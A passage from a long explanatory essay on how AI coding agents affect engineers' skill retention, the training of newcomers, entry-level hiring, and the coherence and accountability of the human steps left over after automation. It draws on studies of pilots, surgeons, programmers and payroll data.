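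More than half of the coding-agent users surveyed in *Hedwig* worried about losing their understanding of the code, but their worry does not show that any of them had become worse at finding faults.

Programmers can also misjudge their own performance. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, developers wrongly believed that AI tools had made them faster. The experiment does not show what happened to their ability to work without AI, but it suggests that programmers could easily be wrong about whether their own skills have declined.

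To measure the loss, researchers would have to give the same programmers comparable faults to find without an agent, before and after several months of using one. This is close to what Pedersen and colleagues did with endoscopists. Until there are such results for programmers, the best guide is the evidence from pilots, who also have to diagnose faults, though in a cockpit that changes much less than a company's software.

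### How often a rare step comes round

Skill decay depends on how long people go without practice, which can be estimated for a leftover step. If a person handles *n* tasks a day and a rare step arises in a proportion *p* of them, it arises *n* × *p* times a day on average, or once every 1/(*n* × *p*) working days.

At the payments company, the rare step is recovering from a failed release. The numbers in this table are invented.

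| Releases a day per engineer | Proportion that fail | Average gap between recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 25 working days |
| 8 | 1 in 50 | About 6 working days |
| 8 | 1 in 200 | 25 working days |
| 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 125 working days |

If an agent lets the engineer handle eight releases a day instead of two and the failure rate stays the same, the engineer performs recoveries four times as often and so gets more practice. Critics of automation tend to overlook this advantage of agents. But if the agent also makes releases four times as reliable, the gap between recoveries returns to 25 working days. If it makes them 20 times as reliable, the gap grows to 125 working days, or almost six months.

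Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the plant as part of their normal work. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The payments company would be in that position at a failure rate of one in 1,000. It should still want the more reliable releases, since it would have a twentieth as many failures to recover from, but the engineer would be less prepared for each one.

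A gap of 125 working days is long by the standards of other fields. Casner and colleagues note that pilots lose the right to fly on instruments if they go more than six months (about 130 working days) without doing so. The gap is also close to the 6.5 months in which people in the 2025 meta-analysis lost half of their gains in accuracy. Neither figure is a safe limit for software engineers, who may start with far more practice than the people in those experiments and work on systems that change faster than an aircraft.

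Some gaps will also be much longer than the average of 125 working days. If failures happen independently of one another, about one gap in seven will be more than twice the average, so some engineers will go a year or more without handling a recovery. Chance determines which engineers these are, so a company that looks only at the average could easily send someone badly out of practice to deal with a failure.

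Recoveries also differ. Undoing a faulty code change may take a single command, while repairing a database that has recorded the wrong charges could take all night. If there are five equally common kinds of failure, each needing its own skill, an engineer with eight releases a day will see each kind about once every 31 working days when one release in 50 fails. When one in 1,000 fails, the interval is 625 working days, or roughly two and a half years.

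The engineer also has to do the work for it to count as practice. If an agent handles nine recoveries out of ten, the gap grows from about six days to about 63. The recoveries that reach the engineer will probably be the ones the agent could not manage, so the engineer will have fewer easy cases for practice. The formula still works if *p* is the proportion of releases in which the engineer recovers the service without much help.

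Frequent practice may not be enough either. The Polish endoscopists still worked without AI on many days, so if their skill did decline, the gaps between those days cannot explain it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists occasional opportunities to perform a skill among the factors that may affect how fast people lose it, but does not establish how many opportunities an expert needs to stay competent.

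### The leftover steps most at risk

Of the engineer's four steps in the payments example, recovering the service is the most at risk from lack of practice. It is the rarest step, and it depends on diagnosis and on keeping track of a changing situation, where the pilots were weakest. The engineer also has little time to relearn it. Someone who needs an hour to get back into practice may do well on a fault that can wait until tomorrow, but a failing service could charge thousands of cards twice in that hour.

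For every fault, the engineer asks the shop what should have happened, so this skill gets regular use. It might improve if the agent frees up more time for the engineer to talk to customers.

It is harder to judge whether engineers will stay good at approving releases and accepting risks. Approving a release well depends on being able to read code and spot a bad fix. The engineer used to practise this by finding causes and writing fixes, which the agent now does. The engineer may still approve releases and accept risks eight times a day, so by the formula, neither skill seems at risk, but approvals keep the ability to read code fresh only if the engineer examines the code each time.

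Approvals also provide little of the feedback that Bainbridge thought people needed to build working knowledge. If one release in 1,000 fails, an engineer who approves everything without reading it will be right the other 999 times. An engineer whose judgment had badly declined would have almost the same record as an expert, so neither the engineer nor the company would have much reason to notice the decline.

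None of the research on pilots or endoscopists tests whether a skill fades when people still do the step that relies on it every day. This kind of loss could be the most common among people who supervise agents, but it could also be minor if reading an agent's work carefully maintains the skill about as well as doing the work.

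## How do newcomers learn the hard steps if agents do the easy ones?

Unlike experienced pilots and endoscopists, who have a skill to lose, an engineer who joins the payments company after its agent arrives may never acquire one. Bainbridge raised this problem in a single sentence. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and she reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations to have.

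She gave no evidence for this, but if it is right, automation looks safer in its first years than it will later. After two good years with its agent, the payments company might conclude that engineers can supervise an agent well. But it would have shown this only for engineers who had already spent years finding faults by hand.

### What the easy steps teach

Easy steps are good for learning partly because newcomers see the results quickly. A newcomer who tries to reproduce the double billing finds out within minutes whether a guess was right, while someone who accepts the risk of a fix may wait months to learn whether that was wise. Bainbridge thought people could gain a working knowledge of a plant only by operating it and seeing the results. Operators who work out for themselves how to control a plant form ideas about how it might behave, which help them think of things to try. She expected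 people who had only classroom teaching to understand and remember little of it.

Easy steps also provide a lot of practice. An engineer who traces two faults a day by hand finds about 500 causes in a year of 250 working days. If an agent traces the causes and only one release in 1,000 fails, the engineer practises diagnosis about twice a year, and only in emergencies.

Third, easy steps make a novice worth employing. A newcomer who can write tests saves a senior engineer some time, which helps make up for the newcomer's questions and mistakes.

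Some easy steps teach very little, though. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions aspiring chefs who spend all day shucking oysters. They probably learn nothing new from the thousandth oyster. An agent that took over only such work could help newcomers learn faster, if someone still had a reason to employ them.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on how much programmers learn when AI helps them. The 52 participants regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran. Everyone had instructions and web search,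 and half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group did not finish significantly sooner, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

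The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice with errors. They typically ran into three while working, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. For example, a programmer might call a function but forget to make the program wait for its result. Fixing that error requires understanding an idea that the whole library depends on.

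How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
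| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. The two people who asked follow-up questions about finished code may have been unusually curious and might have scored well anyway.

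The experiment is good evidence that AI can reduce what people learn from a task, but it is far from showing that a generation of engineers will be unable to find faults. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, none of them needed Trio for a job, and Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded, and it certainly doesn't show that AI made the participants slower.

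Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a worse effect than a chat assistant because agents leave the person even less to do. This seems likely, since the four people who had the assistant write everything worked much as people do with an agent, and they averaged 39%. But the experiment did not include an agent.

A pilot with 20 people supports the main result. The AI group again did worse on the quiz, by a larger margin, and this time it finished sooner. Another pilot failed because about a quarter of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even after a strict warning. This suggests that a company would struggle to make newcomers practise unaided just by asking them to.

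In several of the studies that Shen and Tamkin review, less experienced workers in call centres, consulting and writing tended to gain most from AI. But people can do better with AI without learning. In another study they cite, consultants without a technical background could do more data science with AI, but lost that ability when they lost access to it. The researchers compared AI to an "exoskeleton". The consultants had not learned to do the work themselves, though they had not become worse at anything either.

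AI could also be a good teacher. Some AI products now have modes designed for learning, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode. A newcomer who can ask twenty basic questions without embarrassment might learn faster than one who has to wait for a busy colleague. Shen and Tamkin didn't test these modes or help from a human, but their results suggest that newcomers can use AI without learning less if they use it to understand the work as well as to finish it.

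### Trainee surgeons with nothing to do

An hour with a new library is a poor substitute for years of training. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), the researcher Matt Beane studied trainee surgeons at five hospitals over two years, then conducted interviews at 13 more. He reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) that he watched 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total. Some were traditional open operations, and in others a surgeon operated through a robot.

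In open surgery, trainees start by helping senior surgeons, who need the help, and gradually take on more of the operation. Beane found that this worked well. MIT Technology Review's *Robot surgeons are stealing training opportunities from young doctors* explains that the robot made trainees' "hands in patient" roles unnecessary. In robotic operations, trainees sometimes got only five or ten minutes at the controls on their own, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that they got "ten to twenty times less practice".

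He estimated that at most one in five trainees at top hospitals was succeeding at robotic surgery. Yet Medical Xpress (2018) points out that all of them could legally perform it after training. The successful ones had found ways around the approved training. Some specialised in robotics early, at the expense of their general training. Others spent their spare time on simulators and videos of operations, or ended up operating with very little supervision.

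Beane based these estimates on observation and interviews rather than tests of skill, and hospitals may have improved their training since. The robot was also a tool under a surgeon's control, unlike an AI agent. But trainees had learned by helping senior surgeons, who needed less help once they had the robot, even though they had not decided to stop teaching. With an agent, a senior engineer who used to hand the simpler faults to a junior could also need less help.

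In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane reports similar obstacles in other researchers' fieldwork on start-ups, policing, investment banking and online education. However, a newcomer at the payments company can break a test copy of the system as often as they like, which is a big advantage over surgery, where trainees have no equivalent copy of the patient to practise on.

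### When training stops paying

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains why a company may not train newcomers even though it will need experts later. The economist Gary Becker argued that companies won't pay to teach skills that workers can take elsewhere, because a rival can hire them once they are trained. Junior jobs get around this problem because newcomers earn money for the company while they learn. For example, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts.

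*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models what happens to on-the-job training when AI can do the junior work. In the model, trainees have no money to pay for their training and cannot simply promise to pay later, so they accept wages below the value of what they produce. Kellogg Insight describes two opposite effects of AI. It raises the skill trainees need before they are useful to an employer, because they must be able to do something AI cannot do alone. It may also increase how much a fully trained person can produce.

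What matters is the ratio of the ceiling to the floor. If a fully trained person with AI produces more than about 2.72 times as much value as AI produces alone, the model guarantees that training pays the employer at least as well as it did before AI. (The exact threshold is the mathematical constant *e*.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent alone produces $100 worth of work an hour and a trained engineer with an agent produces $300. The ratio is 3, so the company can count on training to pay off. A better agent then produces $200 an hour alone and raises the engineer's output to $400. Although the engineer now produces more, the ratio has fallen to 2, so training may still pay off but is no longer guaranteed to.

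The model also implies that if AI speeds up learning, firms have less reason to take on trainees. Junior lawyers who skip the menial work can finish their training sooner, so the firm gets fewer years of cheap work from them.

A company's decision will depend on more than this ratio. If it cannot hire trained engineers, or needs people who know its own billing code, it has a reason to train newcomers even at a loss. Becker's problem is also weaker for knowledge of that code than for general programming skill, because knowing the code is of little use to a rival.

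### Jobs that become harder or easier to enter

In some jobs, the leftover steps may be easy enough for newcomers to learn quickly. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, set out the theory behind Autor's point that the effects of automation depend on which tasks it removes. Expertise raises pay and keeps out people who lack it, so a job that loses its less expert tasks should pay more and become harder to enter. A job that loses its more expert tasks should pay less and become easier to enter.

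They tested these predictions using data on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and found both patterns. Their main example compares two kinds of clerk who lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks that took some training, such as checking prices against a government minimum, and kept counting and stocking shelves.

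| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk could do more and companies needed only so much accounting.

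AI could make jobs require more expertise or less. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that it may make many people's expertise less valuable, but may also open previously exclusive occupations to more people. The tasks that people brought to Claude in late 2025 required more schooling than average, so quite a few jobs could come to require less expertise, as inventory clerks' jobs did. People in those jobs might have reason to worry about their pay, but newcomers would have less to learn.

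The payments job doesn't fit either case neatly, because the agent takes both beginner steps, such as writing simple tests, and the expert work of finding causes. Recovering a failed service still requires expertise, but engineers no longer do the steps they used to learn it from. The theory is more useful for predicting who will qualify for such a job than for explaining how people become qualified.

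### Fewer first jobs

If newcomers are becoming less useful to employers, we should see some sign of it in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

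For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they now have 89. They would have 110 if they had kept pace, so the shortfall is 19%. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

This shortfall arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or were dismissed. It was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Both details fit the idea that AI is replacing the work newcomers used to do. The pay data fit less well. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that pay rises where a job becomes harder to enter, but pay changed little. However, the data leave out bonuses and company shares, and wages can be slow to adjust.

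Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, and other researchers have proposed several other causes. Rising interest rates seem to explain little of it, since the gap between the most and least exposed groups stays at about 18 percentage points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. The role of remote work is more disputed. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, but adjusting for it in the ADP data only shrinks the gap to about 15 points.

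Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. This could mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also reflect the effect of AI, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from formal education.

Some of the decline also came before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young people in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to the middle of 2020 and has since fallen by about 30. So nearly half of the fall only reversed a pandemic boom. The other 17 points are harder to dismiss, because the decline continued for more than three years after the boom was gone.

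The ADP figures may not represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two gaps are close (23 and 21 points). The evidence for a decline in entry-level office work is therefore fairly strong, but how much of the decline is due to AI is still uncertain.

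The cause of a drop in entry-level hiring matters less for how newcomers learn than for economic policy. People who aren't hired don't get to practise the easy steps, whether the reason is AI agents or the pandemic. But payroll data don't measure how well the people who are hired learn. An occupation that will need fewer experts in ten years also needs fewer beginners now.

### Programmers who never learned machine code

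Newcomers may not need what the easy steps teach, although the argument so far has assumed that they will. Most programmers today never learn machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. They write in a higher-level language, which software such as a compiler translates. Writing machine code was once an essential skill, and hardly any programmers miss it. Newcomers could similarly learn to direct agents and never trace a fault by hand.

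Shen and Tamkin partly accept this reasoning. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz so that small syntax errors, which an AI query can easily correct, wouldn't affect the scores. They also expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less in future. They kept questions on debugging, reading code and concepts because people need those skills to supervise AI.

The comparison with machine code is less reassuring than it looks, because programmers who skipped machine code still started with easy steps. They wrote small programs in the new language, got them wrong and read the error messages. Higher-level languages removed one layer of work, but the layer above still included everything from beginners' exercises to the hardest design problems. The payments agent, by contrast, takes easy steps from the same layer as the hard ones left to people.

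Newcomers who learn the new job directly will therefore need easy versions of it. A junior engineer might direct an agent to change an internal report, decide what counts as finished, and find out the next day whether the people who use the report agree. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines something similar for call centres, where a new worker would progress from basic calls to harder cases, then to evaluating quality, designing the AI's conversations and eventually supervising operations. Workers would practise mainly on the AI's output instead of customers' calls. The paper leaves open whether companies will pay for this career path or just hire fewer juniors.

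Programmers can also ignore machine code because compilers very rarely make mistakes. Agents would deserve the same trust only if they made very few errors that take the old skill to catch. An engineer who releases eight of an agent's fixes a day would release 2,000 a year.

| Fixes with an error that only the old skill would catch | How often one engineer meets such an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 times a year |
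| 1 in 10,000 | Once every 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Once every 500 years |

At one in a million, the company could reasonably let its engineers lose the skill, unless a single error could ruin the company. At one in 100, every engineer needs the skill. At one in 10,000, a company with 100 engineers would still see 20 such errors a year, so it would need a few specialists. Compiler specialists similarly understand machine code so that other programmers don't have to. But one team can serve everyone who uses its compiler, while the payments company has to develop its own experts on its billing code.

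The agent's errors also have to be visible. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An agent that in one case out of 100 stops and reports that it cannot find the cause may be safer than one that in one case out of 10,000 gives a wrong but convincing answer.

In late 2025, Claude succeeded at about 60% of the tasks under an hour long that companies had automated with it. Agents have improved a great deal since, and many of those failures were probably easy to see. But if the remaining failures were hidden, raising the success rate to 99% would reach only the first row of the table.

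Some work, such as Claude's translation of the Bun project, is already close to what a compiler does. Fixing the double billing is different, because someone first has to ask the shop what should have happened. Newcomers will still have to learn to ask that question however reliable agents become at writing code, and they can practise as long as the company leaves conversations with shops to people.

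A company has to decide what to teach before it knows how reliable agents will become. If it teaches newcomers to find faults by hand and agents turn out to be as dependable as compilers, it will have wasted some money on salaries. If it doesn't teach them and agents fall short, it may not notice the missing skill until the engineers who learned by hand have retired.

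## Do the leftover steps add up to a coherent job?

The payments agent leaves an engineer four steps: asking the shop what should have happened, accepting the risk of a fix, approving the release and recovering from a failure. The engineer could be good at all four and still have a bad job, because the steps have little in common except that the agent doesn't do them, and the agent does most of the work that connects them.

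In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) describe a coherent set of steps from two directions. From the bottom up, the steps draw on the same information and knowledge, and the person and machine don't compete for the same controls. From the top down, the steps serve a goal that the person can see and pursue, adapting the work as conditions change. For example, an engineer in charge of a whole release could decide to send the new version to ten shops before the rest, because a fault would then be easier to spot and undo. An engineer who only approves releases and recovers from bad ones has less room to make that choice, because the agent monitors the release between those two steps.

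Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements for any division of work. Each party must be able to do each of its steps, and must also be able to do all of them together under realistic conditions. The division must not create an unreasonable amount of teamwork, and it must suit the way the work unfolds over time. Designers must also choose it deliberately, preferably before they build the technology, while changes are still easy to make. A designer who follows the leftover principle checks only whether the machine can do each of its steps, which covers half of the first requirement.

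Their example of steps that clash when a designer divides them comes from the cockpit. A pilot uses the control column to raise or lower the aircraft's nose, while an autothrottle adjusts engine thrust. Although the two controls are separate, the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose) and speed affect each other, so when the autothrottle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch.

Something similar could happen at the payments company after a bad release. If the engineer is restoring the old version while the agent keeps restarting processes that look unhealthy, each will be changing the system while the other tries to steady it. A list of who does what would not reveal this problem. Feigh and Pritchett note that many such links become visible only in a detailed simulation or real operations.

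### Measuring coherence in a cockpit

In *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments*, Kim (2011) developed measures for this and other problems with function allocation. Johnson's report to NASA describes the measures and applies them to its simulated flights into Los Angeles.

The modeller first draws the work as a hierarchy. The top level of the cockpit hierarchy has two goals, to fly and land safely and to save fuel and time. The next level has three priorities, such as following flight rules. Below that are six general functions, such as managing communication, and then ten steps, such as controlling airspeed. The levels above a step explain why someone does it, and the levels below a goal explain how they achieve it.

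An item has a single owner if everything in it belongs either to the pilot or to the automation. The coherence level is the highest level, counting from the bottom, at which a party is the single owner of at least one item. A pilot with only scattered steps is at level 1, and a pilot who handles all communication is at level 2. The coherence percentage covers the whole hierarchy:

coherence percentage = items with a single owner ÷ all items × 100

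The level is a coarse measure. Johnson gives two example divisions that both reach level 2, although 14 of the 21 items (67%) have a single owner in one and 15 (71%) do in the other.

The report then scores the four divisions that it simulates. The last two columns show separate measures of responsibility and interruption.

| Division of work | Coherence level | Items with a single owner | Coherence percentage | Automated steps the pilot still answers for | Interruptions per flight |
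|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 2 | 14 of 21 | 67% | 3 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 15 of 21 | 71% | 2 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 2 | 14 of 21 | 67% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 3 | 16 of 21 | 76% | 0 | 1.03 |

The highly automated division ties for the lowest score, even though it gives nearly everything to the automation. The automation received instructions from air traffic control, but the pilot still had to confirm them and change radio frequencies, so neither was solely responsible for communication. In the mostly automated division, the pilot also received the instructions, and the score rose to 71%. Giving that step back made the pilot's job more coherent, but a designer following the leftover principle would have no reason to try this, because the machine could do the step.

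The mixed division separates managing the route from managing the descent. These tasks are closely linked, as pitch and thrust are, and Johnson's report cautions designers about giving such functions to different parties.

The percentages may exaggerate how coherent all four divisions are. Each of the ten steps at the bottom of the hierarchy has a single owner, so every division scores at least 48% regardless of how its steps fit together. The best and worst divisions differ by two of the remaining eleven items.

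Coherence can also conflict with other aims. The mostly manual division scored best on coherence, but its automation interrupted the pilot's briefings and checklists more than five times as often as the automation in the highly automated division. Most of the difference seems to come from an alert that appeared when the aircraft was more than 10 knots too fast. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) therefore advises designers to consider these measures together and look for trade-offs.

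Johnson's report checks whether the measures detect problems described in earlier research. It does not test whether real crews fly better when their work is more coherent, so the coherence percentage is useful for noticing a fragmented job, but 76% is not a prediction of performance.

### Scoring the payments job

The payments example has one goal (stop the double billing), four groups and eleven steps, 16 items in all. The table compares the leftover division with one that gives the person all of Decide and Release and the agent all of Understand and Change.

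| Item | Leftover division | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Divided | Divided |
| Understand | Divided | Agent |
| Decide | Divided | Person |
| Change | Agent | Agent |
| Release | Divided | Person |
| Eleven steps | One owner each | One owner each |
| Items with a single owner | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Coherence percentage | 75% | 94% |

The eleven steps alone account for 69 of the 75 percentage points in the score. The only other item with a single owner is Change, which belongs to the agent. The engineer has no whole group, so the engineer's coherence level is 1 and the agent's is 2.

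When steps are assigned in whole groups, the engineer compares the fixes, accepts the risk, approves the release, watches it and recovers the service if it fails. These steps share information. For example, an engineer who notices while comparing the fixes that one might delay refunds will know to watch refunds after the release.

The division would still have problems that the percentage score does not reflect, including problems of workload and competence. The agent would need access to the shop's messages to ask what should have happened. The engineer would have to watch live payments for long periods, which people do badly, and might have to recover a service after taking no part in the diagnosis.

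The score also does not distinguish a good set of whole groups from a bad one. There are 14 ways to divide whole groups between the engineer and the agent so that both have work, and all score 94%. One of them leaves the engineer with only writing and testing the fix. If the agent did everything, the score would be 100%, even though the engineer would have no job.

The measure also gives shared work a lower score. If the engineer and the agent found the cause together, as a designer following the complementarity principle might prefer, neither finding the cause nor Understand would have a single owner. The score would fall from 94% to 81% (13 of 16), even though the engineer would be better prepared for a failed release.

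Finally, the result depends on how someone draws the hierarchy. The company could put the engineer's four leftover steps in a group called "Oversight" and the agent's seven in another called "Engineering". The hierarchy would then have 14 items, 13 of them with a single owner, and the leftover division would score 93% although nobody's work had changed. Johnson's report acknowledges that the numbers reflect the modeller's choices as much as the division of work, but argues that comparisons are still useful if the groups follow real links between means and ends. "Oversight" fails that test because asking the shop about a second order and restoring a database serve no common end except the overall goal.

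Later researchers have treated coherence as one goal among several. *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation* divides work between a person and a fleet of drones delivering supplies after a disaster, and it looks for divisions that do well on coherence, task performance and mental workload. This is better than ranking divisions by coherence alone.

### Responsibility without authority

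Even a coherent job can leave a person answering for work they don't control. In function allocation, having authority for a step means carrying it out, and having responsibility for it means being accountable for the result. Feigh and Pritchett observe that people dividing work among themselves consider both, but designers who give work to a machine often consider only authority. Unless the machine is proven safe in all foreseeable conditions, a person stays responsible for what it does.

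David Woods called this the "responsibility-authority double-bind" in 1985. A person who doesn't know enough to check the machine has to trust it, and may easily trust it too much or too little. If something goes wrong, others will probably treat the misplaced trust as human error, although it began with how the work was divided.

In Johnson's highly automated division of work, the automation managed the aircraft's descent, its route and its communication with air traffic control, but the pilot was responsible for all three. The pilot therefore had to make extra checks, such as confirming the target altitude. The simulated pilot skipped these checks when it was overloaded or was reacting to whatever was most noticeable. This result is partly an assumption, because the modellers had given monitoring a low priority, but it is plausible that a busy person might stop checking a step while still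 responsible for it.

If the payments engineer is responsible for the whole repair, that includes seven steps that the agent does under the leftover division. Dividing the work by whole groups, with the agent doing Understand and Change, makes the engineer's job much more coherent but still leaves the engineer responsible for six steps that the agent does.

Moving the responsibility can reduce the mismatch. Johnson's report assumes that the autopilot is certified for basic tasks such as holding a heading, so it does not count those tasks as mismatches. The payments company could similarly make the team that maintains its test system responsible for whether the tests ran properly, leaving the engineer responsible for interpreting the results.

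*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found the same problem, which it calls "accountability-authority asymmetry", in interviews with 16 American workers who used AI or other automated decision systems in healthcare, finance and management. It was clearest among five bank employees whose systems approved or refused loans. One said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another could not tell two customers, who were friends in very similar situations, why the system had approved one and refused the other.

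Some of the bank employees also knew things the system seemed to miss. Two described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The employees thought these circumstances mattered, but they had little opportunity to add this information to the system or change its result.

The doctors in the study had a different experience because they still made the final decision. They wanted the system to help them check its advice, for example by warning that a scan was of poor quality. The bank employees wanted explanations they could pass on to customers. The interviews show that "a person in the loop" can describe two very different jobs, though sixteen interviews cannot show how common either one is, and most of these systems did much less than an AI agent.

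Like the doctors, an engineer who approves a release has the formal authority to refuse it, but that authority may be weak in practice. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the system had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The payments engineer could be in this position after the agent has compared the fixes and recommended one, especially if refusing it would delay a repair the shop has been waiting for.

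*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which discusses agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers for poorly designed systems". In its example, an agent may prepare the validation of an invoice, but the finance department owns the booking and the payment. That ownership is real only if the company gives the reviewer time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject the agent's work.

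### Counting the handovers

Dividing work also creates handovers. If the payments steps run in order and the release fails, the work passes between engineer and agent six times under the leftover division. Three of these handovers return it to the engineer, who has to rebuild the context each time. The table compares this with three other divisions.

| What the agent does | Coherence percentage | Agent's steps that the engineer answers for | Handovers |
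|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, under the leftover principle | 75% | 7 | 6 |
| Understand and Change | 94% | 6 | 3 |
| Change only | 94% | 3 | 2 |
| Everything | 100% | 11 | 0 |

Handovers also differ in how much extra work they create. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this for work that passes from one employee to another. It distinguishes handovers at natural seams, where the work has produced something self-contained such as a signed-off specification, from handovers partway through a piece of work, where the next person has to reconstruct the context. The same distinction seems useful for handovers between people and agents. A tested fix with a clear description is a fairly good place to hand over, while a half-finished diagnosis is a bad one.

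Their model also explains why employers sometimes give people jobs that include odd leftover tasks. A professor wipes the board during a lecture, although a university could pay someone else much less to do it. Finding that person, explaining what to wipe and waiting for them to finish would cost the university more than having the professor do it. In this model, AI could make jobs broader or narrower. If AI takes over the skilled part of some tasks, an employer can add them to a job without paying for as much extra skill. But if AI also makes handovers easier, for example by summarizing what the last worker did, the employer has less reason to keep tasks together.

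### Why agents take neighbouring steps

Demirer and colleagues' main argument is that companies save time by giving AI several steps in a row, which they call a chain. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps in one go, and the data scientist would check only the report.

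Suppose that prompting the AI and checking its final result takes *t* minutes, and that the steps in the chain have probabilities of success *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. If the worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds, the expected time is:

expected time = *t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it needs only one check per attempt. The next table uses numbers from one of the paper's examples and treats the time units as minutes.

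| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected minutes with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A designer who follows the comparison principle would give A and B to the person and C to the AI, which would take 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 minutes. But if the AI does all three and the person checks only C, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI gets all three right only about one time in four, so the person checks about four attempts, at four minutes each.

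The person is almost twice as fast as the AI at step B, but the AI does B in the arrangement that takes the least time. If the person did B by hand, the chain would break, and they would then have to do A by hand or check it separately, which takes 25 minutes either way. So a person can lose a step to the AI because of the neighboring steps, even if the person is better at it.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

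This threatens the payments engineer's place in the middle of the process. The engineer accepts the risk after the agent compares the fixes and before it writes one, so a company that counted only minutes would be tempted to let the agent continue without stopping. Chaining therefore tends to give the agent a continuous run of work and leave the person with checks at the end. This may make the agent's job more coherent, but not the person's.

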